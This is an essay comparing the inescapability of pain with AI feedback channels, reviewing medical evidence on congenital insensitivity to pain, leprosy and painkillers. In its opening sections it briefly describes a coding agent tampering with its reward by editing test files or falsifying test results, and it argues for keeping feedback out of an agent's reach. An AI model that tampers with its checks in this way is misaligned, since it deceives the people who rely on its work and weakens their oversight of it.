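# Why evolved agents cannot switch off their own pain, and what this suggests for tamper-resistant AI oversight

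## Pain, reward and feedback channels

Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies injury or the threat of it. It makes a person or animal stop whatever is causing the damage and makes them less likely to do it again. Engineers correct many artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a loosely similar way, by scoring what the system did and then adjusting it to score better next time. Either kind of correction could fail if the agent could simply turn the signal off. People cannot do this with pain, and some of the reasons may bear on how engineers should build the signals for AI systems.

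In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins asks why damage should hurt at all. He describes pain as a rule of thumb in the brain to stop what you are doing and not do it again. A painless "little red flag" in the brain would seem to serve the same purpose, yet a burn can cause agony for days. Dawkins suggests that animals have competing impulses and would overrule a flag more often than they would overrule real pain, though he says he has no decisive answer. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018, later revised) puts the same puzzle in computing terms. Hunger and thirst interrupt us much as a pop-up window does, and we can usually dismiss them after some thought, but pain keeps interrupting.

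### Nociception, sensation and unpleasantness

Nociception is the process by which nerves detect actual or threatened tissue damage, whether or not anyone feels it. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from pain in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, which sets out the definition that the International Association for the Study of Pain now uses. Pain is a sensory and emotional experience, and nobody can infer it from activity in sensory neurons alone.

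Nociception is useful even without pain. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, credit it with the fidgeting that keeps pressure from damaging skin and joints. They also repeat other researchers' observation that pain begins only where these subtler cues have failed to protect the body. So something like Dawkins's painless flag may already exist for small threats, but the escalation to pain still needs explaining.

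Pain combines a sensation, which locates and grades the damage, with an unpleasantness, which motivates action. The two normally occur together, but drugs and brain injuries can separate them. Gwern quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reported in 1978 that patients given morphine after pain had begun often said it was as intense as before but they no longer minded it. Gwern also cites a 1999 case report of the reverse, in a man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that process touch. When the researchers applied heat to one spot on his arm, he became agitated and reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in the arm, but rejected words such as "burning" or "slight pain". The stroke evidence comes from a single patient, and the morphine evidence relies on patients' descriptions of their own states. Still, the stroke seems to have impaired the sensation and morphine the unpleasantness,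 which is hard to explain if pain is a single thing.

A note to the association's 1979 definition, which Raja and colleagues reprint, excluded from pain any experience that resembles it but is not unpleasant. By that standard, Dennett's patients were no longer in pain, whatever they said. For correcting behaviour, the label matters less than the patients' loss of motivation to do something about the damage. Aversive feedback is the broader term for a signal that provides this motivation, making an agent avoid or stop what it is doing.

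### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action, the situation changes, and the agent receives a reward. Training then updates the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely, with the aim of increasing reward over the long run. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) describes a simulated mouse in a maze that gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point for bumping into a wall, and lost 0.1 points for every other move, so slower routes to the goal scored lower.

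The update can be very crude. Gwern quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on a program that learned to play the video game Pong. Suppose the program plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. Training then makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and the other 17,600 less likely. Many of those decisions are mislabeled, since a good return of the ball counts as bad if the program goes on to lose. Over thousands of games, good returns occur more often in wins, so the errors average out. The reward affects the program only through this update. If the engineers stop running it, the program will stay the same however often it loses.

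### The four stages of a feedback channel

A feedback channel is the path from what is measured to the resulting change in the agent's behaviour. The table shows its four stages for a person who picks up a hot pan and for an AI agent that writes code and learns from test results.

| Stage | Burnt hand | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Heat opens ion channels in nerve endings in the skin | Tests run the agent's program and record which checks pass |
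| Transmission | Nerve fibres carry impulses to the spinal cord, and spinal pathways carry them on to the brain | A results file passes from the test machine to the training software |
| Evaluation | Many brain regions together produce a location, an intensity and an unpleasantness | A scoring program turns the results into a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise |
| Update | The person guards the hand while it heals and handles the next pan differently | The training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely |

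The biological column simplifies considerably. For the sensor stage, Nesse and Schulkin count at least 28 ion channels of the type that responds to temperature and similar changes. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives examples of the nerve cells involved, located in the dorsal root ganglia, which are clusters beside the spinal cord, and in the trigeminal ganglion, which serves the face. The stages also do not always run in order, because a spinal reflex can pull the hand away before the brain has evaluated anything.

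The division is useful because a channel can fail at one stage while the others keep working. Leprosy deadens the nerves at the periphery, some spinal cord lesions block transmission, and morphine given after pain has begun removes the unpleasantness but leaves the sensation. Similarly, in the coding agent's channel, a test could check the wrong thing, the results file could be corrupted, the scoring program could have a bug, or the training software could discard the score. Any of these could happen by accident, but an agent with permission to edit the files could also cause some of them itself, which makes reward tampering possible.

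The update stage is easy to overlook because we expect an animal that feels pain to act on it. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) tested the stage's effect on 2,000 simulated floor layers whose knees wore out at different, hidden rates. Without a pain signal, the average working life ended at age 55.2. With a signal, a memory of which tasks had hurt, and gentler tasks to switch to, it ended at 59.6. Workers who felt the signal but remembered nothing past the day gained only about one of those 4.4 years. The knee hurts only during the harmful work, so once a worker without memory changes task, the signal fades, the better-paid job seems harmless again, and the worker returns to it. Memory did not always help. A simulated care robot served 323 months with the signal and 51 without it, but retaining a memory of the signal shortened its service by 34 months. Maass's agents never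 change their parameters during a life, so the update stage has to include changes to a stored memory as well as retraining.

### Slow and fast optimisation

Someone or something has to build the feedback channel. Gwern describes pain, firms and some AI systems as cases of two-level optimisation, in which a slow outer process shapes a fast inner learner. The outer process selects on results that are hard to fake, such as death or bankruptcy, but each result carries very little information. A bankruptcy gives a single bit of information about millions of decisions. The inner learner gets much richer feedback and improves much faster, but it may improve at the wrong thing.

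Gwern's example from machine learning is a 2018 DeepMind system that learned to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each of 30 agents learned quickly from an internal reward, which gave it points for events within a match, such as taking a flag. But an agent can collect many points while its team loses, so a slower process compared the agents by who won and replaced weak ones with mutated copies of strong ones. This adjusted how many points each agent received for each event.

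Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, applied the same structure to damage sensors in a simulated bricklayer's knee. Their outer loop searches for the sensor settings φ that maximise the expected value of

P(θ\*(φ)) − γD

where θ\*(φ) is the behaviour that the inner learner arrives at when it trains with those sensors, P is how well that behaviour does the job, D is the total damage to the knee, and γ sets how much damage counts. The inner learner's own reward includes a penalty whenever the sensors signal risk. While it trains, the sensor settings stay fixed. The only thing it controls is how hard the bricklayer works, so it can quieten the signal by easing off and in no other way. The researchers do not offer the system as a model of real nerves, and it is no evidence about how pain evolved. It does show in miniature what it means for a channel to be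 out of the learner's reach.

For pain, natural selection is the outer process and the learning brain is the inner one. Gwern also calls the painfulness of pain a ground truth, an outer check that operates within a single life. That seems slightly too strong. Selection acts on reproduction, and pain is only an indirect signal of threats to it, one that can be badly wrong, as in chronic pain. For an AI system, the designers have the outer role. They choose the tests, the scoring rule and the files the agent may edit, and unlike natural selection they can look ahead.

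### Why a negative reward is not thereby pain

It is tempting to equate negative reward with pain and positive reward with pleasure. Tomasik shows with a little algebra why this fails. Suppose that every episode lasts exactly T steps and that the agent receives reward r₁ at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. Now add the same constant c to every reward. The new total is

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + Tc

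Adding a constant c to every reward over T steps raises the total by Tc whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which course of action is best. If two courses over ten steps earn −3 and −8, adding 1 to every reward changes the totals to 7 and 2, and the first is still ahead by 5. A large enough constant makes every reward positive, but an agent that fled from damage before will still flee from it.

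The result depends on episodes of fixed length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid world in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it does best by taking the shortest route. If it gains 1 point per step instead, it does best by never reaching the goal. Tomasik similarly argues that an agent able to end its own life would do so at once if its rewards were all negative and it valued being dead at zero. He doubts that this is enough to equate negative reward with pain and positive reward with pleasure, because he would still expect pain and pleasure to differ if he knew exactly when he was going to die.

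Tomasik prefers to distinguish what an agent seeks from what it avoids, though he concedes that this distinction is also blurry. A program that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. In reinforcement learning, an action is discouraged when it earns less reward than the alternatives, so a reward of 2 discourages an action if another would have earned 7. Low reward can therefore be aversive feedback in the functional sense, but reward values don't show whether the system feels anything.

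### The argument from pain to AI oversight

The argument concerns voluntary switches, which would let an agent silence a feedback signal whenever it chose. Animals clearly do have conditional gates, which weaken the signal under set conditions that the agent does not choose. For example, Nesse and Schulkin note that endorphins, the body's own opioids, reduce sensitivity to pain in severe danger, when an injured animal still has to act.

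1. Lacking pain is harmful: people who cannot feel it accumulate serious injuries.
2. Agents that could silence their pain at will would often do so when they should not.
3. Natural selection has therefore left animals without a voluntary switch.
4. AI systems under correction are like animals in the relevant respect: given the means to silence or alter their feedback, they too would use it wrongly.
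5. So the feedback channels that correct AI systems should be out of those systems' reach.

Gwern's essay is the fullest statement of the link between pain and machine learning, and the first three steps come from it. Gwern argues that people plan too poorly and have too much to learn within one life to be trusted with an off switch for pain. The last two steps extend that reasoning to AI oversight.

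The third step does not follow from the first two alone. Dawkins points out that natural selection acts on animals' suffering only where it affects survival and reproduction, so a gentler system might be missing only because selection never favoured one.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and Gwern's own essay gives a reason to doubt it. Gwern concedes there that a superintelligent AI able to plan every movement flawlessly would not need painful pain. In a piece published by Boing Boing (2011), Dawkins made a related suggestion that a clever species might need less pain than a dull one, because it can work out for itself what to avoid. If so, the comparison with animals would fit the most capable AI systems least well. But cleverness helps only when the agent wants what the signal protects. A person who ignores a burn ruins their own hand, whereas a coding agent that falsifies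 its test results harms whoever runs the program, and a better planner might falsify them more skilfully. That is a good reason to keep the tests out of the agent's reach, but it depends little on the comparison with pain.

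## What happens to people who feel no pain

The argument from pain to AI oversight begins with the medical claim that people who cannot feel pain accumulate serious injuries. Researchers cannot test this by removing pain from healthy volunteers for years, so the evidence comes from people in whom a rare mutation, an infection or brain damage has disrupted some stage of the pain system. Most of these conditions also cause other harm, so working out which injuries come from the missing pain takes care.

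### Children born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel it. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a guide for clinicians, puts the prevalence at about one in a million. To diagnose the condition, a doctor presses a pen onto the patient's nail bed with a force of 5 to 10 kg, which most people find very hard to bear, and watches for any attempt to pull away.

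*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes some of the clearest cases. The work started with a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street, pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers had examined him. They then studied six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan, none of whom had ever felt pain. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in the first four years of life, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections. Doctors diagnosed these only afterwards, because the child was limping or had stopped using a limb.

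The children were otherwise healthy, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. They could feel touch, pressure, tickling and warmth. When an examiner squeezed their Achilles tendon or drew blood, they felt it but did not find it unpleasant. The older ones had worked out what should hurt and acted as if in pain after football tackles.

All six had mutations in both copies of SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7. Nerve cells fire when their sodium channels open, and pain-sensing cells contain a lot of Nav1.7. To check that the mutations disabled the channel, the researchers put either the normal gene or one of the three families' versions into cultured human kidney cells and measured the current across the cell membrane. The normal channel carried a peak current of 373 picoamperes per picofarad, a unit that adjusts for cell size. The mutant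 versions carried 5 or 6, which was not statistically different from the 3 measured in cells without the channel.

Cox and colleagues thought the nerves most likely failed to fire, though they could not rule out a fault in the spinal cord or brain. Later research, cited in *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs with congenital insensitivity*, suggests that the nerves do fire but the signal stops where they connect to the spinal cord. On either account, the feedback channel fails before the evaluation stage, so the brain receives nothing to find unpleasant. The dog paper describes two littermates that had a mutation in the same gene and had suffered fractures and burns.

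Other mutations disable the same nerves in different ways. NTRK1 encodes a receptor for nerve growth factor, which pain-sensing nerve cells need to develop and survive. The SCN11A mutation is more surprising because it makes a sodium channel overactive. According to *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold*, this keeps the nerve cell permanently depolarised, so it cannot produce new impulses.

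The table compares three of the genes and is based mainly on GeneReviews. A Charcot joint is a joint that disintegrates with use after its nerves stop working normally.

| Gene | Fault in the pain-sensing nerves | Sweating | Intellect | Charcot joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCN9A | They develop but lack a working Nav1.7 channel | Normal | Usually normal | Yes |
| NTRK1 | They do not develop and survive | Absent or much reduced | Impaired in most patients | Yes |
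| PRDM12 | They do not develop properly | Reduced in some patients | Usually normal | No |

### Overheating, impulsiveness and early death

Doctors call the NTRK1 condition congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (the inability to sweat). Papers on it often report that about 20% of patients die early. Sasnur, Sasnur and Ghaus-ul (2011), in *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, attribute these deaths to overheating, so the figure is not the death rate from living without pain. Axelrod and Gold-von Simson (2007), in *Hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathies*, trace the patients' fevers to the lack of sweating and note that hot surroundings can bring on convulsions. Abdel-bari, Fawzy and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, treat the 20% as an older figure for deaths before the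 age of three, and add that earlier diagnosis and closer supervision seem to have improved survival considerably.

Statistics on this disease are somewhat suspect. Sasnur and colleagues put its incidence at 1 in 25,000, while Abdel-bari and colleagues put its prevalence at about 1 in 125 million. The second figure implies fewer than 70 patients worldwide, yet GeneReviews' *NTRK1 Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites an estimate of 130 to 210 in Japan alone.

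The Pakistani children with SCN9A mutations sweated normally, and their families reported no rise in early deaths. The boy who jumped off the roof might still have died because he felt no pain, and Cox and colleagues cite him as someone who never learned to avoid severe risks. *Guided growth in the correction of knee deformity in patients* (Baghdadi, Saberi and Baghdadi, 2021) reports a similar case among six children in Tehran who had knee surgery. One of them died at 16 from injuries in a street fight, but he also had an intellectual disability and behavioural problems, and had dropped out of school. Two deaths with so many possible causes are weak evidence that people need pain to survive to adulthood.

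Most people with NTRK1 mutations have some degree of intellectual disability, and many of the children are hyperactive and impulsive. This also makes their injuries harder to interpret, because such children might hurt themselves often even if they could feel pain. The SCN9A cases are therefore especially important. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three Bedouin girls with the same father, aged 15, 5 and 3, all of normal intelligence and all able to sweat. They had burns, old fractures and bone infections, had lost toes and the tips of their tongues, and had pulled out their own teeth.

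A much older case is similar, though nobody could test the boy's genes. In 1938 the doctors Frank Ford and Lawson Wilkins described a nine-year-old with an IQ of 104, in a paper that Vandam and Fink reprinted in *Pain*. At two he broke a bone in his leg and went on walking. At five he had sand in one eye for several days before his mother noticed the inflammation, and he permanently lost some of his sight. At eight he sat on a hot radiator until it burned a two-by-three-inch wound at the base of his spine, which he never mentioned.

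Intelligence seems to help up to a point. Cox and colleagues also describe a British girl who had bitten her fingers since she was teething. By the time she was five, adults had taught and reasoned her out of it, and the sight of blood upset her. But at four she had broken a bone in her foot, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it, because the redness without pain looked like a skin infection. Reasoning could protect her only from injuries she could see herself causing. Internal illness poses the same problem. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman of normal intelligence, from another SCN9A family, who had appendicitis without pain.

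### How joints break down

Joints are especially vulnerable to damage that nobody can see. Pain makes someone with a sprained ankle limp, lean on the other leg and rest. Even uninjured people fidget before pressure harms a joint, a habit that Nesse and Schulkin credit to nociception. A person who lacks these cues keeps loading the joint in the same way. Small fractures form under the cartilage, fragments break loose and the surface collapses. Baghdadi and colleagues explain that in the knee, these small injuries concentrate force on the outer side. The leg bends further out of line, and without treatment the knee can dislocate.

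Bonanno, O'Keane and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children*, searched the records of two Paris hospitals and found ten children treated for such injuries between 2010 and 2024. Six had congenital insensitivity to pain, three had malformations of the spinal cord and one had cerebral palsy. The list of injuries has 21 entries for the six children with congenital insensitivity and one for each of the other four. One of the six had a broken thighbone and a disintegrating elbow at age one. Another had his leg amputated above the knee after two kinds of knee surgery.

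Those numbers show how bad the injuries can get, but not how common they are, because the search picked out only children who had them. The six also included two pairs of brothers. Case reports have the same problem, because doctors write up patients whose injuries are striking. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Syndrome With Hidrosis in a 17-Year-Old Female* (Paul, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who used a wheelchair and had lost several fingers and toes. *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment* (Yu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who came to the clinic with five painless leg fractures in two years. The girl whose surgery Sasnur and colleagues reported had a seven-year-old brother with a milder form of the condition. He had bitten his tongue but had no bone or joint problems, and his case might never have been reported if his sister had not needed an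 operation.

Patient selection can also make the condition look milder than it is. The Tehran surgeons refused elective operations to patients with severe intellectual disability or self-mutilation, so the six children in their series were probably healthier than the average patient with the condition. GeneReviews calls Charcot joints "almost universal" in older patients, which suggests that selection cannot explain most of the joint damage. However, that description is also based on the patients specialists see.

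Researchers have a longer-running dispute over whether the missing pain ruins these joints. One theory is that people without protective sensation keep injuring the joint. The other is that the nerve disease also disrupts control of the blood vessels, which increases blood flow to the bone. The bone then loses mineral, and ordinary knocks break it. Bonanno and colleagues describe experiments from the early 1900s in which researchers cut the sensory nerve roots of cats. Numbness alone did not damage the cats' joints, but numbness with repeated trauma produced the typical lesions. However, cutting the roots removed all feeling from the limb, not only pain.

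Bonanno and colleagues think that the true explanation probably combines the two theories. Several other findings suggest that loading the joint matters a great deal:

- Patients with SCN9A mutations develop Charcot joints even though their sweating and blushing seem normal, so a general failure of the nerves that control blood vessels is unlikely to be the whole cause.
- In a group of 14 children and young adults with congenital insensitivity, 87% of the Charcot joints were in the legs, which carry the body's weight.
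- Only 1 to 1.5% of children with spinal cord malformations develop Charcot joints, although many have reduced feeling in their legs. Some of these children are also paralysed and put little load on their joints.

The PRDM12 patients are harder to explain. They apparently do not get Charcot joints, yet *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that three of its five patients had lost the tip of the tongue and three had broken limbs. Two of the five could feel pain in parts of the body, and perhaps that is enough to protect joints. It is impossible to tell from five patients, four of whom share a mutation.

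Poor healing must also account for some of the severity of the injuries, though it does not explain why a child walks on a broken leg. Axelrod and Gold-von Simson report that skin and bone heal poorly in the NTRK1 condition, so a fracture that another child would have recovered from may leave a patient with a deformity.

### Leprosy and diabetes

Leprosy deadens nerves in the hands and feet of people who used to feel pain there. Until the middle of the twentieth century, most doctors believed that the disease made flesh rot and fall off. Papagiannis's *Paul Brand and the myth of rotting flesh* recounts how Brand, a surgeon, came to doubt this while working in India. Drugs had already cured the infection in the patients he met, yet they were still losing parts of their hands and feet. He was struck by the strong grip of a patient whose hand had curled into a claw, which meant the muscles still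 worked. He also saw patients walk on open wounds and put their hands into live coals without flinching.

Brand suspected that his patients were injuring themselves without noticing. He persuaded a group of young patients to inspect their numb limbs regularly, find a cause for every new wound and protect themselves from the next one. They traced wounds to splinters, tight shoes and hot stoves, and some to rats that bit them as they slept. Once they began treating each wound as soon as it appeared, new deformities almost stopped.

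This is close to an experiment. The patients' nerve damage had not changed, but they now looked for injuries and acted on them. If rotting flesh had been the cause of the damage, inspection should have made little difference. Papagiannis gives no counts and mentions no comparison group, and the volunteers were unusually keen, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction seems clear enough. Brand later tried to automate the warning with an artificial pain signal.

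These patients had felt pain earlier in their lives, so they had every chance to learn what burns, unlike a child who has never been hurt and might touch a stove out of ignorance. Their knowledge did not protect them, presumably because nobody can pay attention to every shoe and splinter all day.

Diabetes is a much more common cause of numb feet, and it is one of the diseases that produce Charcot joints in adults. According to Papagiannis, Brand's methods worked equally well on diabetic patients. But diabetes also damages blood vessels and slows healing, so an ulcer on a diabetic foot is weaker evidence about the effects of losing pain than a burn on the hand of someone already cured of leprosy.

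Leprosy and SCN9A mutations have different weaknesses as evidence. Leprosy damages several kinds of nerve and leaves patients poor and neglected, but these patients grew up feeling pain and had normal brains. SCN9A mutations leave touch and intelligence intact, but few patients have been described, and doctors may have reported the worst cases. Selective reporting, poor healing or intellectual disability could each explain part of the record. None of them explains why a bright boy stayed on a hot radiator, or why leprosy patients did better once they checked their feet. The evidence therefore supports the claim that losing pain leads to serious injury, but not the claim that it usually kills people young. None of these people chose to lose their pain, so we cannot infer from their injuries what someone who could switch pain off at will would do.

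### People who feel some pain

A reduced pain signal might be enough to prevent most of the harm. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish patient, since named as Jo Cameron. Doctors discovered her condition when she was 66. She needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. The year before, surgeons had replaced her hip, which was severely degenerated but, she reported, had never hurt. She had cut and burned herself many times, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled it.

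Cameron has two genetic differences that together seem to disable FAAH, an enzyme that normally breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is made by the body and acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more of it than the average of four comparison subjects. The affected genes are active both in the brain and in the clusters of sensory nerve cells beside the spinal cord, so it is hard to attribute her insensitivity to one stage of the feedback channel.

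Cameron's case is partly encouraging, since she reached her late sixties fit and active, with arthritis her only medical condition. Her wounds healed quickly, so poor healing is unlikely to explain her worn hip, although many people her age with normal pain also need a hip replacement. Her injuries are hard to attribute to painlessness alone, mainly because anandamide also affects fear and memory. She scored zero on an anxiety questionnaire, reported that she never panicked, and often forgot words or where she had put her keys. Someone that fearless and forgetful might regularly burn herself while cooking even if she felt pain normally. Her son carries one of her two genetic differences and is less insensitive to pain than she is. Gwern adds that he often scalds his mouth on hot food and drink, which fits the idea that even a partial loss of pain leads to injuries.

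The Marsilis, an Italian family with a mutation in the gene ZFHX2, feel only some kinds of pain. According to GeneReviews, these include headaches, lower back pain and the pain of childbirth, and the family's intelligence is normal. Gwern reports that they feel pain from an injury, but it fades quickly. They have had broken bones and scars, but have avoided the worst injuries seen in people who feel no pain at all.

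If that is right, a short burst of pain may be enough to make someone drop a hot pan but too brief to make them rest a broken wrist. It would also help explain why a burn goes on hurting for days, which puzzled Dawkins. One family is weak evidence for this, especially since its members also vary in which sensations they have lost.

### Pain that people feel but do not mind

Congenital insensitivity removes both the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness, so it cannot easily show which of them protects the body. It does show that ordinary touch is not enough to protect it. The boy on the radiator could tell what was touching him and where, but this gave him no reason to move away. He could distinguish the sharp end of a pin from the blunt end, yet he did not wince when a doctor pushed the pin into his skin. Squeezing his Achilles tendon hard did not change his pulse.

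However, touch detects contact rather than damage, so a fairer test would be someone who still feels pain as pain but is not bothered by it. This seems to be true of people with pain asymbolia, which can follow brain damage. They recognise a stimulus as painful but do not treat it as a threat. If the sensation of pain is what protects people, they should be fairly safe. If the unpleasantness is what protects people, they should injure themselves much as the Pakistani children did. Gwern writes that they maim and kill themselves, which would show that the unpleasantness is what matters, but cites no cases.

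Lobotomy, an operation that cut connections to the front of the brain, apparently had an effect similar to morphine's. In the passage that Gwern quotes, Dennett reports that patients felt intense pain afterwards but did not mind it. Some researchers described morphine's effect as a reversible lobotomy. But patients who receive morphine before pain begins say that they feel no pain at all, even though they are not numb. Since morphine does not always leave the sensation intact, only patients who receive it after pain has begun can help to separate the two parts of pain.

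Even those patients cannot show whether minding pain prevents injury, because they are usually in bed while someone else looks after the wound. Lobotomy damaged judgement and initiative, so if its patients burned themselves more often, the operation could have caused this without changing their pain. Gwern classifies asymbolia as useless and the pain of lobotomy and morphine patients as useful, although in all three the person feels pain and does not mind it. If the unpleasantness of pain protects people, lobotomy and morphine should remove that protection too, whatever relief they bring.

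The stroke patient who found heat unpleasant but could not describe it is the opposite case and offers some support, since unpleasantness could move him to act without a normal sensation. But he would have had trouble finding the cause with his eyes shut. On this evidence, unpleasantness probably motivates a person to act and sensation helps direct the response, so a person needs both to deal with an injury well. A much better test would compare the number of burns and fractures among people with asymbolia with the number among people with similar brain damage who still mind pain.

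## When pain is relieved, and when it will not stop

People who have never felt pain tend to injure themselves badly, but someone who takes a painkiller after losing a tooth usually comes to no harm. Nesse and Schulkin treat the safety of painkillers as evidence that pain is often stronger, or lasts longer, than the body needs. This complicates the first step of the argument from pain to AI oversight, because if people can do without much of their pain, perhaps only a little of it protects them.

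People who take painkillers for a few days seem to be rarely harmed by missing a warning that pain would have given them. Painkillers also have serious side effects, but these are less relevant here because feeling more pain would not have prevented, for example, a stomach ulcer. Neogi, Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *Observed efficacy and clinically important improvements in participants with osteoarthritis*, list stomach, heart and kidney complications from non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as naproxen, and note that guidelines do not recommend them for long-term use in any patient.

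### The smoke detector principle

It makes sense to put up with a smoke detector that often goes off over burnt toast, because missing a fire can be fatal. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that natural selection has tuned the body's defences, including pain, coughing, vomiting and anxiety, in the same way.

Suppose that a response costs C_R and gives complete protection against a danger that would otherwise cost C_D. An animal that responds pays C_R whether or not the danger is real. An animal that does nothing pays C_D if the danger is real, which has probability p, so its average cost is pC_D. Responding is therefore the cheaper policy when

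p > C_R / C_D

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the loss from responding, the threshold is 1%. In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that may be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do the equivalent of 10,000 calories of harm. If each noise has a 1% chance of being a lion, 99 out of 100 will be false alarms on average. Running from all 100 uses 10,000 calories, as much as the animal would lose in the one attack this prevents. At any higher probability, running is the better choice.

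Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is strictly true only of noises right at the threshold. A roar from a nearby bush is much more likely to be a lion, so the overall share of false alarms depends on the mix of noises the animal hears. The threshold is also higher if the response gives only partial protection. If running prevents half of the expected harm, the animal should run only when the chance of a lion is above 2%, rather than 1%.

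Better information reduces false alarms. Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and 20 of them are lions. If all rustles sound alike, each has a 2% chance of being a lion, so the animal should run every time, and 980 of its runs will be wasted. If it can also smell something suspicious in all 20 lion cases and in 98 of the others, it can ignore any rustle without that smell. False alarms then fall from 980 to 98 and total runs from 1,000 to 118, and the animal still escapes every lion. Most of its runs are still false alarms because lions are rare.

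The principle explains why painkillers are so often safe, but also why their safety record can mislead. Someone who silences 100 alarms at the 1% threshold will probably suffer no harm about 99 times, but the harm in the remaining case will be as great as the benefit of all the relief. We should therefore expect a long run of harmless doses even if natural selection set the alarm correctly. Nesse gives the example of patients who develop pneumonia because doctors suppressed their coughing too much after surgery.

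A patient may also have information that the pain system lacks. Once a doctor has X-rayed a broken wrist and put it in plaster, the patient knows about the injury and cannot easily bend the wrist, so more pain is of little use. Our ancestors had no X-rays or plaster, so the same pain may have been much more useful to them.

The rule is less helpful for explaining why a burn should hurt for days, because as stated it covers only responses that are either on or off. Nesse extends the idea to graded responses and expects them often to be more intense than the situation requires. But the harms and benefits of one more day of pain are much harder to estimate than those of running from a lion.

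### Antibodies against nerve growth factor

The strongest trial evidence of harm from a painkiller that may have blocked a useful warning comes from osteoarthritis, in which joint cartilage breaks down and the surrounding bone changes. The drug, tanezumab, developed by Pfizer and later Eli Lilly, is an antibody that binds to nerve growth factor and keeps it from reaching the receptor that people with the NTRK1 form of congenital insensitivity to pain lack. In adults with working pain nerves, injured and inflamed tissue produces nerve growth factor, which makes the nerves more sensitive. Tanezumab was meant to reduce this extra sensitivity.

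Tanezumab reduced pain in early trials. But in April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of unusual joint damage in patients taking the drug and halted the trials, according to an agency briefing document (FDA, 2021). *Lessons learned in translating pain knowledge into practice* (Becker, Effraim and colleagues, 2023) dates the halt from 2010 to 2015. Later trials excluded patients with certain joint conditions, restricted the use of NSAIDs alongside tanezumab and checked patients' joints with X-rays.

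The main concern was rapidly progressive osteoarthritis. In the milder type, the space between the bones narrows by at least 2 mm within a year. In the more severe type, bone collapses or disappears. The trials counted both types, certain fractures, and areas of dead bone together.

The largest of the later trials followed 2,996 patients with arthritis of the hip or knee for up to 80 weeks. In *Long-term safety and efficacy of subcutaneous tanezumab versus nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Hochberg and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned them to an NSAID or to one of two doses of tanezumab, injected every eight weeks. The table shows the rate of joint events in this trial and in two placebo-controlled trials that the FDA analysed together. One patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

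| Joint events per 1,000 patient-years | Comparison group | Tanezumab 2.5 mg | Tanezumab 2.5 mg, then 5 mg | Tanezumab 5 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial against NSAIDs | 14.8 | 38.3 | Not tested | 71.5 |
| Two trials against placebo | 0 | 24 | 6 | 46 |

The group that moved from the lower dose to the higher one had oddly few joint events, but the numbers were small and this was probably chance. Otherwise, the higher dose was clearly worse. The FDA calculated one extra joint event a year for every 43 patients who took the lower dose instead of an NSAID, and one for every 17 who took the higher dose. The lower dose also roughly doubled the risk of needing a joint replacement, although one of the three trials found no increase.

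The benefits were modest. In the trial by Hochberg and colleagues, the higher dose reduced pain more than NSAIDs did at 16 weeks, but patients did not rate their arthritis as better overall. The lower dose, which Pfizer wanted to sell, had no statistically significant advantage over NSAIDs.

Pfizer proposed a safety programme that would use yearly X-rays of the knees and hips and watch for the pain of rapid joint destruction, even though the drug itself reduces pain. In March 2021, outside advisers voted 19 to 1 that this programme would not ensure that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting of the Arthritis Advisory Committee* (2021). The European Medicines Agency's *Raylumis* (2021), named after the drug's proposed brand, records a recommendation against approval that September and a formal refusal in November. Pfizer and Eli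 Lilly had already announced on 26 October that they were ending development worldwide because of the outcomes of the US and European reviews.

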